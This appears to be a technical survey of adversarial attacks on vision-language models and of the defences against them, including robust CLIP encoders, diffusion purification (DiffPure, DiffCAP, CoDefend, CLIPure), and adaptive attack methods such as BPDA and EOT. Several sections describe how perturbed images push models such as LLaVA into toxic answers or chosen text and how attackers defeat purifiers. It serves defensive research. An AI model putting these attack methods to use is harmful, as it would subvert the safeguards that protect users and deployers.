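Transferred images had no measurable effect on the DAFT model, but they did not do great damage to the ordinary one either. One can work out from these numbers when the defence pays for itself. If every wrong answer is equally bad, the DAFT model gives more correct answers overall only when at least 60% of the images carry a transferred attack. For direct attacks the break-even point is about 24%. (In practice a wrong answer that an attacker has arranged may be much more costly than an ordinary mistake, which would lower both thresholds.)

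### Dual fine-tuning against FARE

For their main comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained all the methods on COCO at a budget of 4/255 and tested them with a similar ensemble on 1,000 images per set. Each cell below gives the average caption score, then the average question-answering accuracy.

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 102.4 / 55.3% | 5.9 / 2.5% | 3.1 / 0.4% | 1.4 / 0.0% |
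| TeCoA | 64.7 / 43.0% | 26.6 / 26.1% | 20.9 / 21.3% | 12.6 / 16.0% |
| FARE | 82.7 / 48.1% | 39.2 / 29.0% | 30.6 / 23.6% | 18.8 / 15.2% |
| DAFT | 80.8 / 47.5% | 41.5 / 30.1% | 32.7 / 24.5% | 20.6 / 16.6% |

DAFT outperforms FARE at all three budgets, by about two points on captions and one on questions. With 4,000 questions, sampling alone could produce a one-point difference between two equally good models. The lead is probably real, because it holds across budgets and on most of the individual sets, but it is small and comes with slightly worse performance on clean inputs.

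The FARE results also help check the June study, since a different team trained this encoder on different images. At 8/255, the two teams measured FARE's accuracy on questions at 15.2% and 14.2%, and its caption score at 18.8 and 13.0. Both caption scores are far below the 41.6 that AdvXLCLIP-L reached.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Adversarial training of the projector and language model helps only if the encoder is already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it nearly halved the clean caption score, cut clean accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, and left almost no performance under the ensemble. (Malik and colleagues print an average caption score of 0, but their scores for the two sets, 1.3 and 0.4, average 0.8.) Wang, Xie and colleagues had already tried the same training and report in *Double Visual Defense* (2025) that the model crashed completely.

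With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy under the ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2%, with gains on all four sets of questions. On 2,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three points. The caption score's rise from 41.6 to 43.5 is less convincing. The training also lowered the clean caption score from 96.1 to 92.1 and clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

Here a weak attack would have hidden most of the benefit of adversarial training rather than exaggerated it, because accuracy under the single attack rose by only 1.5 points.

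### Chosen texts and toxic answers

In the targeted tests, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output a web link, a request to reset a password, or an insult. The attack almost always worked with ordinary CLIP. FARE gave partial protection at a budget of 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets, with or without adversarial training of the whole model. However, the test used only 25 images, so even if every attack on them had failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

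To test for toxic output, Malik and colleagues paired adversarial images with about 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit offensive text. None of the models had been trained specifically to resist this kind of attack. A classifier judged the answers, and the table shows the number it labeled toxic.

| Budget | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
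| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 | 261 |

With perturbations of up to 16/255, every robust encoder cut the number of toxic answers by more than half, and the encoders differed only modestly. At 128/255, where each colour value can change by up to half its range, FARE produced more toxic answers than ordinary CLIP. The AdvXLCLIP-L models stayed below 275 toxic answers throughout.

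It is hard to say how many of the remaining toxic answers the images caused, because the prompts encourage toxic text by themselves and the table has no count for unaltered images. The attack also missed the worst case for ordinary CLIP at 64/255, since it produced fewer toxic answers there than at 16/255.

### What the models lose on clean images

Average clean scores hide large differences between tasks. Clean accuracy falls most on images that contain text. In the June study, FARE lowered accuracy on VQAv2 from 75.5% to 67.1%, a loss of about a ninth, and on TextVQA from 42.9% to 31.0%, a loss of more than a quarter. Sim-CLIP scored 24.9% on TextVQA, and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored only 9.8%.

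The training images seem to matter more than robustness itself for reading text, though an encoder that ignores small pixel changes may also ignore thin strokes. AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger encoder trained with only the web stage, reached 42.3% on TextVQA, almost the same as ordinary CLIP. AdvXL-H, which also trained on attacked ImageNet images, reached 21.0%. Web captions often mention the writing in a picture, whereas classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require reading.

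All of the models remain poor at reading text in images under attack. The highest TextVQA accuracy under the attack ensemble at 8/255 was 18.4%, from AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training of the whole model.

Classification without a language model has similar weak spots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested clean zero-shot accuracy on eleven datasets. On STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles, their FARE encoder scored 93.4% and ordinary CLIP scored 99.5%. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images, CLIP scored 63.1%, DAFT 16.3% and FARE 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. FARE and DAFT were trained only on COCO photographs, and their accuracy fell most on satellite images, which COCO does not contain.

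Robust encoders can also make a model more likely to report things that are not there. POPE is a test that asks whether a given object appears in a picture. Ordinary CLIP scored 86.4 on it, FARE 77.1 and AdvXLCLIP-L 83.4. (The score is F1, which combines missed objects and invented ones, and 100 is perfect.)

Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA two encoders, a robust one for safety and an ordinary one for detail, and found that each pair they tested was about as robust as its weaker member. With AdvXL-G and CLIP, clean accuracy on TextVQA rose from 24.3% to 46.2%, slightly above CLIP alone. But the COCO caption score under a single attack at 8/255 fell from 75.6 to 10.9, because the attack could work through the ordinary encoder.

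### Budgets and norms outside the training

The score of a model trained at 4/255 declines steadily as the attack budget grows, both below and above 4/255. The caption scores below are averages under the ensemble for two encoders, both trained at 4/255 and each used in a fully fine-tuned LLaVA.

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 92.7 | 42.7 | 26.8 | 13.6 |
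| AdvXL-G | 87.8 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 35.1 |

FARE lost more than half its clean score under attacks at half its training budget, while AdvXL-G kept 40% of its clean score under attacks at twice its training budget. The training budget alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will withstand. Adversarial training of the whole model, also at 4/255, improved COCO caption scores by three to four points under attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

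The training does not cover every perturbation that is small in other norms. It covers a change of 4/255 to every colour value of a 336×336 image, which has an ℓ2 size of about 9.1, but not a change of 5/255 to a single value, which has an ℓ2 size of about 0.02. That single-value change is surely harmless, but a sticker also falls outside the training because it changes some values by more than 4/255. A model may resist perturbations that it never trained on, but this has to be measured.

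Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) argue in *PDA* that adversarial training often does not generalize to unseen types of attack, to motivate a rival defence that rewords the question and combines the answers. The June study also reports that AdvXLCLIP-L, after adversarial training of the whole model, does about equally well against two other attack algorithms. Both attacks ran at 8/255, so the result tests a change of search method, not a change of norm.

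Malik and colleagues also tested fifteen corruptions that no attacker has optimized, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The table shows how much the COCO caption score fell between the mildest and the most severe level.

| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 47% |
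| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

The paper emphasizes that its preferred encoders do better than FARE and Sim-CLIP. But FARE lost more than ordinary CLIP on thirteen of the fifteen corruptions, and AdvXLCLIP-L lost more on ten. Fog and low contrast may be so damaging because they leave mostly small differences between neighbouring parts of a picture, which adversarial training teaches an encoder to disregard. For a camera on a car, this weakness in fog could matter more than any attack.

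### Does scale remove the trade-off?

Wang, Xie and colleagues say that large-scale adversarial training makes models robust at "little-to-no cost" on clean data. They trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from DataComp-1B, which has about a billion image-text pairs from the web. The table compares its zero-shot accuracy on clean images and under attack at 4/255. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles.

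| | CLIP: clean | FARE: clean | ΔCLIP: clean | FARE: attacked | ΔCLIP: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 23.7% | 46.1% | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 80.2% | 91.3% | 40.7% | 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 43.9% | 63.3% | 9.7% | 42.9% |

Ordinary CLIP scored zero under attack on all four. ΔCLIP is far more robust than FARE and also better on clean images. It beats ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-R and at matching photographs to captions. ΔCLIP's developers ran this comparison themselves, but their claim has some outside support from the June study, which tested AdvXL encoders from an earlier project by two of those developers. With AdvXLCLIP-H, LLaVA had a clean caption score of 100.0, practically the same as with ordinary CLIP, and still scored 44.2 under the ensemble at 8/255.

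We can't conclude from ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP-H that the trade-off is gone, because both are H models, roughly twice as large as the CLIP they are compared with. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP, loses about four points on clean captions and three on questions.

The training data differ as well. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training would require a model with the same size, images and captions as ΔCLIP, but trained without attacks. *Double Visual Defense* does not include such a model in its comparison. OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on a different web collection, scored 46.5% on ImageNet-A, which is 31 points below the original CLIP and almost exactly what ΔCLIP scored. The choice of data alone could therefore explain ΔCLIP's loss on ImageNet-A and its gain on ImageNet-R.

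Adversarial training of the whole LLaVA model gives the cleanest evidence, because the encoder and the data stayed the same. It raised accuracy under attack by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4. The trade-off was still present with an encoder trained at web scale, but scale has made the starting point much better, so the remaining loss of clean accuracy on common tasks is a few points. By the break-even calculation above, AdvXLCLIP-L gives more correct answers than ordinary CLIP once about 9% of images carry a direct attack at 8/255.

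### The cost of training, and a cheaper alternative

Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary training, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues. Each round of PGD requires its own forward and backward pass through the model, so ten rounds followed by a weight update take about eleven times as much compute as the update alone. To save compute on ΔCLIP, the team started with images of 112×112 pixels and two rounds of PGD, then moved to 224×224 with three rounds, and used 336×336 with four rounds only at the end.

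Adapting an already trained CLIP takes much less compute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained each of their encoders on two A100 GPUs. FARE was the fastest method at 159 seconds per training step, DAFT took 162 and the slowest took 171, so training time is hardly a reason to prefer one of these losses to another. After training, a robust encoder runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

Malik and colleagues tested a defence for developers who cannot retrain a model. It adds random noise to every image before an ordinary LLaVA processes it. This raised scores under the ensemble attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, and barely reduced performance on clean images.

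The proposed explanation is that an adversarial image depends on a delicate arrangement of pixels. Noise changed the features of clean images only a little, but it moved those of attacked images a lot, mostly back towards the clean ones. It raised the average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. In the robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, which left little room for improvement.

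The defence also remained effective when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image, but Malik and colleagues state that the results do not extend to a fully adaptive attacker with complete access to the system. They recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who do not know how the image is processed before it reaches the model.

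## How does diffusion purification clean an image or its features?

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, which can disrupt an attacker's arrangement of pixels. A second neural network then removes the noise, so the VLM receives a picture that looks nearly normal instead of a noisy one. The VLM usually needs no retraining. Most purifiers are trained without attacked images, so they do not depend on a particular type of attack.

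### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise that a program has mixed into photographs by a known rule. Once trained, it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, has four steps:

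1. Choose a noise level t between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Mix the incoming image with noise up to that level.
3. Run the diffusion model from t back to 0, removing the noise in small steps.
4. Pass the result to the classifier or VLM.

The second step follows the equation

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

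Here x_a is the attacked image and ε is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every colour value. β sets how fast the noise grows, and in a common schedule it rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. The table shows what this schedule does to an image. Diffusion models usually rescale colour values to run from −1 to 1, so the last column converts the noise back to the 0 to 255 scale.

| Noise level t | Contrast kept, √α | Typical size of the noise |
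|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 10 steps |
| 0.075 | 97% | 32 steps |
| 0.3 | 63% | 99 steps |
| 1 | 0.7% | 127 steps |

In the third step, the network estimates the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more typical of images at that noise level. The program moves the image slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Because the noise is random, purifying the same image twice gives slightly different pictures.

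### How much noise?

If t is too small, the perturbation survives, but if t is too large, the noise also erases the content, and the diffusion model replaces it with plausible details that weren't in the original. Nie and colleagues prove one theorem about each side of this trade-off.

The first theorem shows that as a collection of clean images and a collection of attacked images receive more noise, the statistical difference between them (the KL divergence) shrinks continuously with t. This supports the idea that noise obscures a perturbation, but the theorem does not establish how small the difference is at the noise levels used in practice. At t = 0.075, a perturbation of 8 steps is hard to see in any single colour value, because the noise is four times as large. But the evidence adds up over a whole image, and someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could still detect it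 in a 256×256 picture at more than 100 standard deviations. Since the noise alone does not remove the perturbation, much probably depends on the denoiser, which learned from ordinary photographs and tends not to reproduce such patterns.

The second theorem limits the ℓ2 distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t)\,C_s$$

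where ε_a is the perturbation, γ(t) is half the integral of β up to t, and the two C's are constants. At t = 0 the last two terms vanish, and they grow with t. The bound is therefore lowest when one does not purify at all. It describes the damage that noise can do and says nothing about the benefit. For a 256×256 image with every value changed by 8/255 and t = 0.075, the first term is about 28 and the second at least 160. Such a bound can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

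The evidence that DiffPure works is therefore experimental. Nie and colleagues report up to 5.4 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points more on ImageNet, against attackers who computed gradients through the purifier.

### Pixels or features

A purifier can clean an image's pixels before they reach the vision encoder, or clean the features that the encoder produces. Pixel purifiers work with any model that accepts images, and every later part of the model benefits. They are slow because a large network has to process the whole image many times. A feature purifier may have to process only a few hundred numbers, but it protects only the parts of the model that use those features.

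### DiffPure-VLM: training the model for the noise that remains

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) subtracted the clean image from the purified one to examine what remains after DiffPure is applied at low noise levels. Before purification, the differences from the clean image had the irregular distribution of an optimized attack. After purification at t = 0.05 to 0.15, they looked much like Gaussian noise.

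A VLM that tolerates Gaussian noise should then tolerate purified images, but many do not. With MiniGPT-4, Wang and colleagues used 1,200 provocative prompts, as in the toxicity test by Malik and colleagues, and counted the share of toxic answers:

| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Toxic answers | After DiffPure, t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8% | |
| With Gaussian noise | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| Attacked, 16/255 | 53.6% | 45.0% |
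| Attacked, 32/255 | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| Attacked, 64/255 | 67.2% | 44.5% |

Purification lowered the rate for all three attacks to about 45%, the same as for an image with ordinary noise. It removed the effect of the attacks, but the model still did ten points worse than on a clean image.

DiffPure-VLM deals with this remainder by retraining the vision encoder on about 6,500 examples, roughly 2,000 of them about refusing unsafe requests. Most of the training images have Gaussian noise of varying strength added. Retraining takes about three hours on one A100 GPU. At test time, DiffPure's diffusion model cleans the pixels before the retrained VLM answers. The next table gives the share of toxic answers for the retrained models.

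| Model | Clean image | Attacked, 32/255 | Purified, t = 0.05 | Purified, t = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 11.9% |

After purification, every model's rate of toxic answers was close to or below its clean rate. Retraining alone did not protect the models, since all three gave toxic answers to more than half the prompts when the attacked images were not purified. Retraining also reduced general ability in two of the models. On MM-Vet, a test of varied visual questions, InternVL2 fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4 stayed level.

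Wang and colleagues argue that DiffPure suits their noise-trained models especially well, but their LLaVA results give this little support. A LLaVA model with different safety training and no added noise went from 70.4% under attack to 51.1% after purification, close to its clean rate of 50.3%. Purification restored both LLaVA models almost completely, and the noise-trained one was less toxic to begin with. The argument is stronger for MiniGPT-4, which had been ten points worse on purified images before retraining. In all these tests, the attacker optimized the images against the VLM alone and did not account for the purifier.

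### DiffCAP: adding noise until the embedding settles

DiffPure applies the same noise level to every image, while DiffCAP, the method in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, chooses a level for each one. It uses CLIP's image embedding, a single list of numbers that summarizes the whole image. As in the noise tests by Malik and colleagues, a little noise changes the embedding of an attacked image a lot. Once more noise no longer changes the embedding, the attack has probably stopped working.

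DiffCAP adds noise to the image by raising t in steps of 0.01. After each step, it computes the image's embedding and compares it with the previous one. When their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, 0.96 by default, DiffCAP stops adding noise and a diffusion model denoises the image. The method changes the image's pixels and uses the embedding only to determine when to stop adding noise. It runs the diffusion model at test time.

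To find the threshold, the developers took 100 pairs of clean and attacked images and added noise to both in steps. At first, the embeddings of the attacked images changed more at each step than those of the clean images. The threshold is the average similarity at the point where the two groups became statistically indistinguishable. It hardly depended on the choice of images or encoder, with five CLIP encoders giving values between 0.956 and 0.967.

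The main experiments attacked 500 images per dataset with an APGD ensemble similar to that of Malik and colleagues. The attacker knew the VLM but not the purifier. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2:

| Defence | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
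| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 68.8% | 60.8% | 45.8% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 67.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

DiffCAP loses almost nothing under attack and does far better than FARE, but the two did not face the same test. FARE's defence is the encoder itself, so an attacker who knows the model knows the whole defence, while still knowing nothing about DiffCAP. Malik and colleagues found that images built against ordinary CLIP, without knowledge of FARE, hardly affected the FARE model either. Such attacks are fragile enough that JPEG-DL, a trainable form of JPEG compression, restored most of the caption score at 2/255. At 16/255, however, JPEG-DL scored only 5.0, compared with 109.7 for DiffCAP and 100.0 for DiffPure.

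DiffCAP also appears to raise the caption score for clean images, from 115.5 to 120.4. But the undefended model's scores match those Schlarmann and colleagues published earlier, so the scores with and without DiffCAP may come from different random samples. In a smaller side-by-side test of LLaVA with and without DiffCAP, the clean score fell slightly with DiffCAP, from 125.9 to 122.2.

DiffCAP's advantage over DiffPure is less consistent for classification with CLIP. At 4/255, DiffCAP's accuracy on ImageNet-R was 81.1% (87.2% clean), compared with 79.7% for DiffPure. On CalTech101, DiffCAP scored 80.9% (82.6% clean) and DiffPure scored 83.1%.

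DiffCAP adds about 1.1 seconds per image and needs 2.5 GB of GPU memory, while DiffPure takes 2.3 seconds and 2.7 GB. Denoising takes most of the time. Each round of adding noise and computing an embedding takes only about 10 milliseconds, so stopping early saves time overall.

How much of the gain comes from adapting to each image? The developers also ran DiffPure at two fixed noise levels and measured how far its caption scores fell below DiffCAP's:

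| DiffPure's noise level | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.02 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 18.2 |
| t = 0.075 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

The trade-off from the theorems appears here in practice, as the lower level is better against the weak attacks but worse against the strong one, which was the only one that took the purifier into account. At the two smaller budgets, lowering the fixed level closes about half the gap to DiffCAP. Adapting the level to each image may account for the rest.

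The stopping rule is also not fully automatic. For attack budgets above 4/255, the developers set a minimum noise level of 0.04 by hand to make sure DiffCAP removed enough of the perturbation. A defender does not know an attacker's budget in advance, so they would have to use this minimum for every image or risk stopping too early.

### What DiffCAP's theorems prove

The developers say that DiffCAP has a "provable recovery region": with enough noise, an attacked image returns to its original label. Their first theorem concerns a classifier h, such as CLIP with a fixed list of captions. It assumes that scaling all pixel values by the same factor never changes the classifier's answer. It also assumes that when one adds noise to the clean image, one class wins with probability at least p₁, and no other class exceeds a smaller probability p₂. This has to hold at every noise level from 0 to 1.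 Now define

$$M = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{2\,\|\epsilon_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\right)^2\right)$$

where ε_adv is the perturbation and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. M is small when the perturbation is small or the winning class leads clearly. If M is no larger than the starting value of β, the theorem gives a level t_min from which the same class is also the most probable one for the noised attacked image. The proof applies a known result about randomized smoothing.

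The assumption about every noise level is very strong. At t = 1, the image keeps less than 1% of its contrast, yet the same class must still score highest by the same margin. That class also need not be correct. If noise causes CLIP to classify a particular dog as a cat, the theorem implies that CLIP will classify the attacked version as a cat too.

The condition on M fails in the developers' own experiments, where β starts at 0.1. If the winning class has a probability of 99% under noise and every other class has at most 1%, the theorem allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 0.75 when image values range from −1 to 1. An attack that changes every value of a 224×224 image by 2/255 has a size of about 6.1 on that scale, about eight times what the theorem allows.

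This condition is stricter than the proof needs. For t_min to be at most 1, M only has to be below the average value of β, which is about 10, and in the example M is 2.1. With this weaker condition, the theorem covers the attack, but only from t_min = 0.45 onwards, where the image has lost almost two-thirds of its contrast. DiffCAP usually stops before t = 0.075, so its good results come from noise levels at which the theorem gives no guarantee, even with a generous margin.

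The theorem also does not cover the denoiser. It describes the most probable label for a still-noisy image over all possible draws of noise. The deployed system draws noise once, denoises the image and gives it to a VLM. The proof does not rule out that the denoiser changes the content, or that an unlucky draw leads to a wrong answer. The developers write only that one "can expect" the diffusion model to recover the clean image.

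Their second theorem supports the stopping rule. It assumes that, beyond t_min, the embedding changes by at most a fixed multiple L of any change in the image. It then shows that the expected change in the embedding between two neighbouring noise levels, if both use the same draw of noise, has an upper bound that falls as t rises. The actual changes could still rise and fall beneath this bound. A stable embedding is also not necessarily correct. Close to t = 1, the embedding is stable because hardly any of the image is left.

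The theorems explain why the method might work, but they don't amount to a certificate for the deployed pipeline. They give no radius for a particular image within which the final answer provably stays the same. The developers argue that their guarantee carries over to LLaVA when it picks an answer from a numbered list. The same gaps would remain, because LLaVA too would answer once, from a denoised image. (A denoiser can be part of a real certificate if the system takes a vote over many noisy copies.)

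### CoDefend: learning from attacked images

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) criticize DiffPure in *CODEFEND* because its output can differ from the clean image more than the attacked image does. Their purifier learns what to restore from pairs of attacked and clean images. It builds on InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits an image according to a written instruction, which in this case is to remove adversarial noise.

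The diffusion takes place in a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress pictures and restore them, turns the clean image into a smaller array of numbers, z. The program adds noise to z, and the network U learns to estimate this noise with the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - U(z_t,\, t,\, E(I_{\text{adv}}),\, c_T)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where z_t is the noisy version of z, E(I_adv) is the autoencoder's encoding of the attacked image, and c_T is the instruction. In use there is no clean image, so everything the purifier knows about the picture comes from the attacked one. The autoencoder finally turns the cleaned array back into pixels.

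CoDefend runs a diffusion model at test time and conditions it on the autoencoder's features rather than those of the VLM that CoDefend protects. The VLM receives an ordinary image, so the defender can use CoDefend like a pixel purifier. Zhu and colleagues can therefore place it in front of a commercial model without knowing the model's weights. They also add a text defence, in which a language model writes a protective sentence to put before the user's question.

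Training the purifier on attacked images makes it less independent of specific attacks, which was part of the appeal of purification, because it may overfit to the attacks in its training set. Zhu and colleagues report that the purifier also works against attacks it was not trained on. To check the effect on features, they ran 121 attacked images through BLIP-2's vision encoder. Before purification, the average similarity between the attacked images' features and those of the originals was only 0.34. Purification moved the features back towards those of the originals.

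### CLIPure: moving the embedding

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) change CLIP's embedding of an image instead of the image itself, because attacked images are easier to distinguish from clean ones by their embeddings. They attacked 512 ImageNet photographs and used different models to estimate how probable the clean and attacked versions were. A pixel diffusion model gave attacked photographs almost as high a probability as clean ones, while models of CLIP embeddings separated the two groups well. However, these attacks targeted CLIP's answers, and an attacker who knew about CLIPure could also search for embeddings that have high probability under these models.

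CLIPure splits the embedding z into a length r and a direction u. In each of ten steps, it turns the direction towards more probable embeddings and then restores the length:

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla_u \log p(z), \qquad z \leftarrow r\,u$$

Here η is the step size. The method has two versions, which differ in how they estimate the probability p(z). At test time, CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion model that generates CLIP embeddings in the image generator DALL-E 2. It adds noise to the embedding and treats the embedding as probable if the model can predict that noise well. CLIPure-Cos uses no diffusion model. It treats an embedding as probable if it is similar to the embedding of the unfinished caption "a photo of a."

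Zhang and colleagues tested both on 1,000 images per dataset with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They intended the attacker to know the purifier and compute gradients through it.

| | CIFAR-10: clean | 8/255 | ImageNet: clean | 4/255 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 95.2% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.4 ms |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 10 ms |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 0.4 ms |

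On the same GPU, DiffPure took 2.2 seconds. CLIPure-Cos adds almost no computing time, but the robust accuracies in this table, which suggest almost complete protection, are wrong. Each purification step is a gradient calculation, so an attacker has to differentiate that gradient. A setting in the test code prevented this, so the attack followed misleading directions and missed many images that it could have broken. In a revised version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues explain the mistake and conclude that CLIPure-Cos is not an effective defence.

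A short calculation shows why it could hardly have worked. The gradient of a cosine similarity only ever combines the two vectors involved. After any number of steps, the purified embedding is therefore Az + Bb, where b is the embedding of the unfinished caption and A and B are numbers. Apart from a common factor, the score for class c, whose caption has the embedding t_c, is

$$A\,(z \cdot t_c) + B\,(b \cdot t_c)$$

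The first part is the score the attacker has already manipulated. The second depends on the image only through B, and it is similar for all classes if "a photo of a." is about equally close to every class caption. The purifier has no information it could use to restore the right order. CLIPure-Diff does not have this limitation, because its network can move an embedding in any direction.

In the published figures, accuracy sometimes rose with the attack budget, which was a warning sign because worst-case accuracy cannot. On StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff scored 65.9% at 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues had attributed this to the randomness of the diffusion model. Accuracy also rose on two more of the thirteen datasets in that test.

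The mistake also affects DiffCAP's evaluation, which compares classification results using the same figures for CLIPure that Zhang and colleagues had reported for CLIPure-Cos. Its results for LLaVA point to a separate limit of feature purification. Under attack at 2/255, LLaVA's caption score was only 4.9 with CLIPure, compared with 4.0 for the undefended model. CLIPure cleans only the one vector that summarizes the image, while LLaVA writes its captions from the features of the individual patches, which CLIPure does not clean.

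Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation of CLIPure-Diff with an attack that needs no gradients. They report that CLIPure-Diff still resists attacks on classification much better than earlier defences.

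## What is left when the attacker knows the defence?

In the VLM tests above, purifiers mostly faced attackers who did not know about them. An attacker who does know can search for a perturbation that survives purification, which lowers accuracy much further. Estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 74% to 47%, and later to 17% for attackers who get ten tries. Researchers took more than two years to reach the 17% figure because attacks on purifiers are easy to get wrong.

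### How an attack can fail for the wrong reason

PGD moves each pixel in the direction the gradient indicates. If a defence makes the gradient useless, PGD may fail to find a harmful change even when one lies well within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier receives it. Both 100 and 101 become 96. Since tiny changes have no effect, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can still change what the classifier receives, for example by raising 100 to 105, which rounds to 112.

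JPEG compression contains a rounding step of this kind. Attackers usually get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence on the image but, when computing the gradient, replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, often one that returns its input unchanged. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports that, in tests on the open VLM Qwen3-VL, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of the PRAC attack from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers optimized through the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%, so a little under half of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker not accounting for the compression.

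BPDA works well against JPEG compression because a compressed picture looks much like the original. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so treating them as if they returned their input unchanged gives a poor gradient, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). A diffusion purifier that withstands BPDA may therefore still be weak.

Randomness causes a different problem. A purifier draws new noise each time, so the gradient from one run may reflect that particular draw more than any lasting weakness. Attackers therefore average over N runs φ₁ to φ_N, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

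$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(\phi_i(x)), y)$$

Here f is the classifier behind the purifier. Each run takes a lot of computation, since the purifier may call a large network a hundred times, and computing the exact gradient normally requires storing intermediate results from every call. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this combination of randomness and heavy computation as the main difficulty in testing purifiers. Testers have often saved computation by approximating the gradient, averaging over few runs or stopping the search early, but each shortcut can make the defence look better than it is.

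Some warning signs of an unreliable test take little extra work to check. Accuracy should not rise with the attack budget, but it did for CLIPure. If accuracy keeps falling when the attack runs for longer, the original run was too short. An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does. A test that passes all these checks can still miss the worst case.

### Re-testing DiffPure

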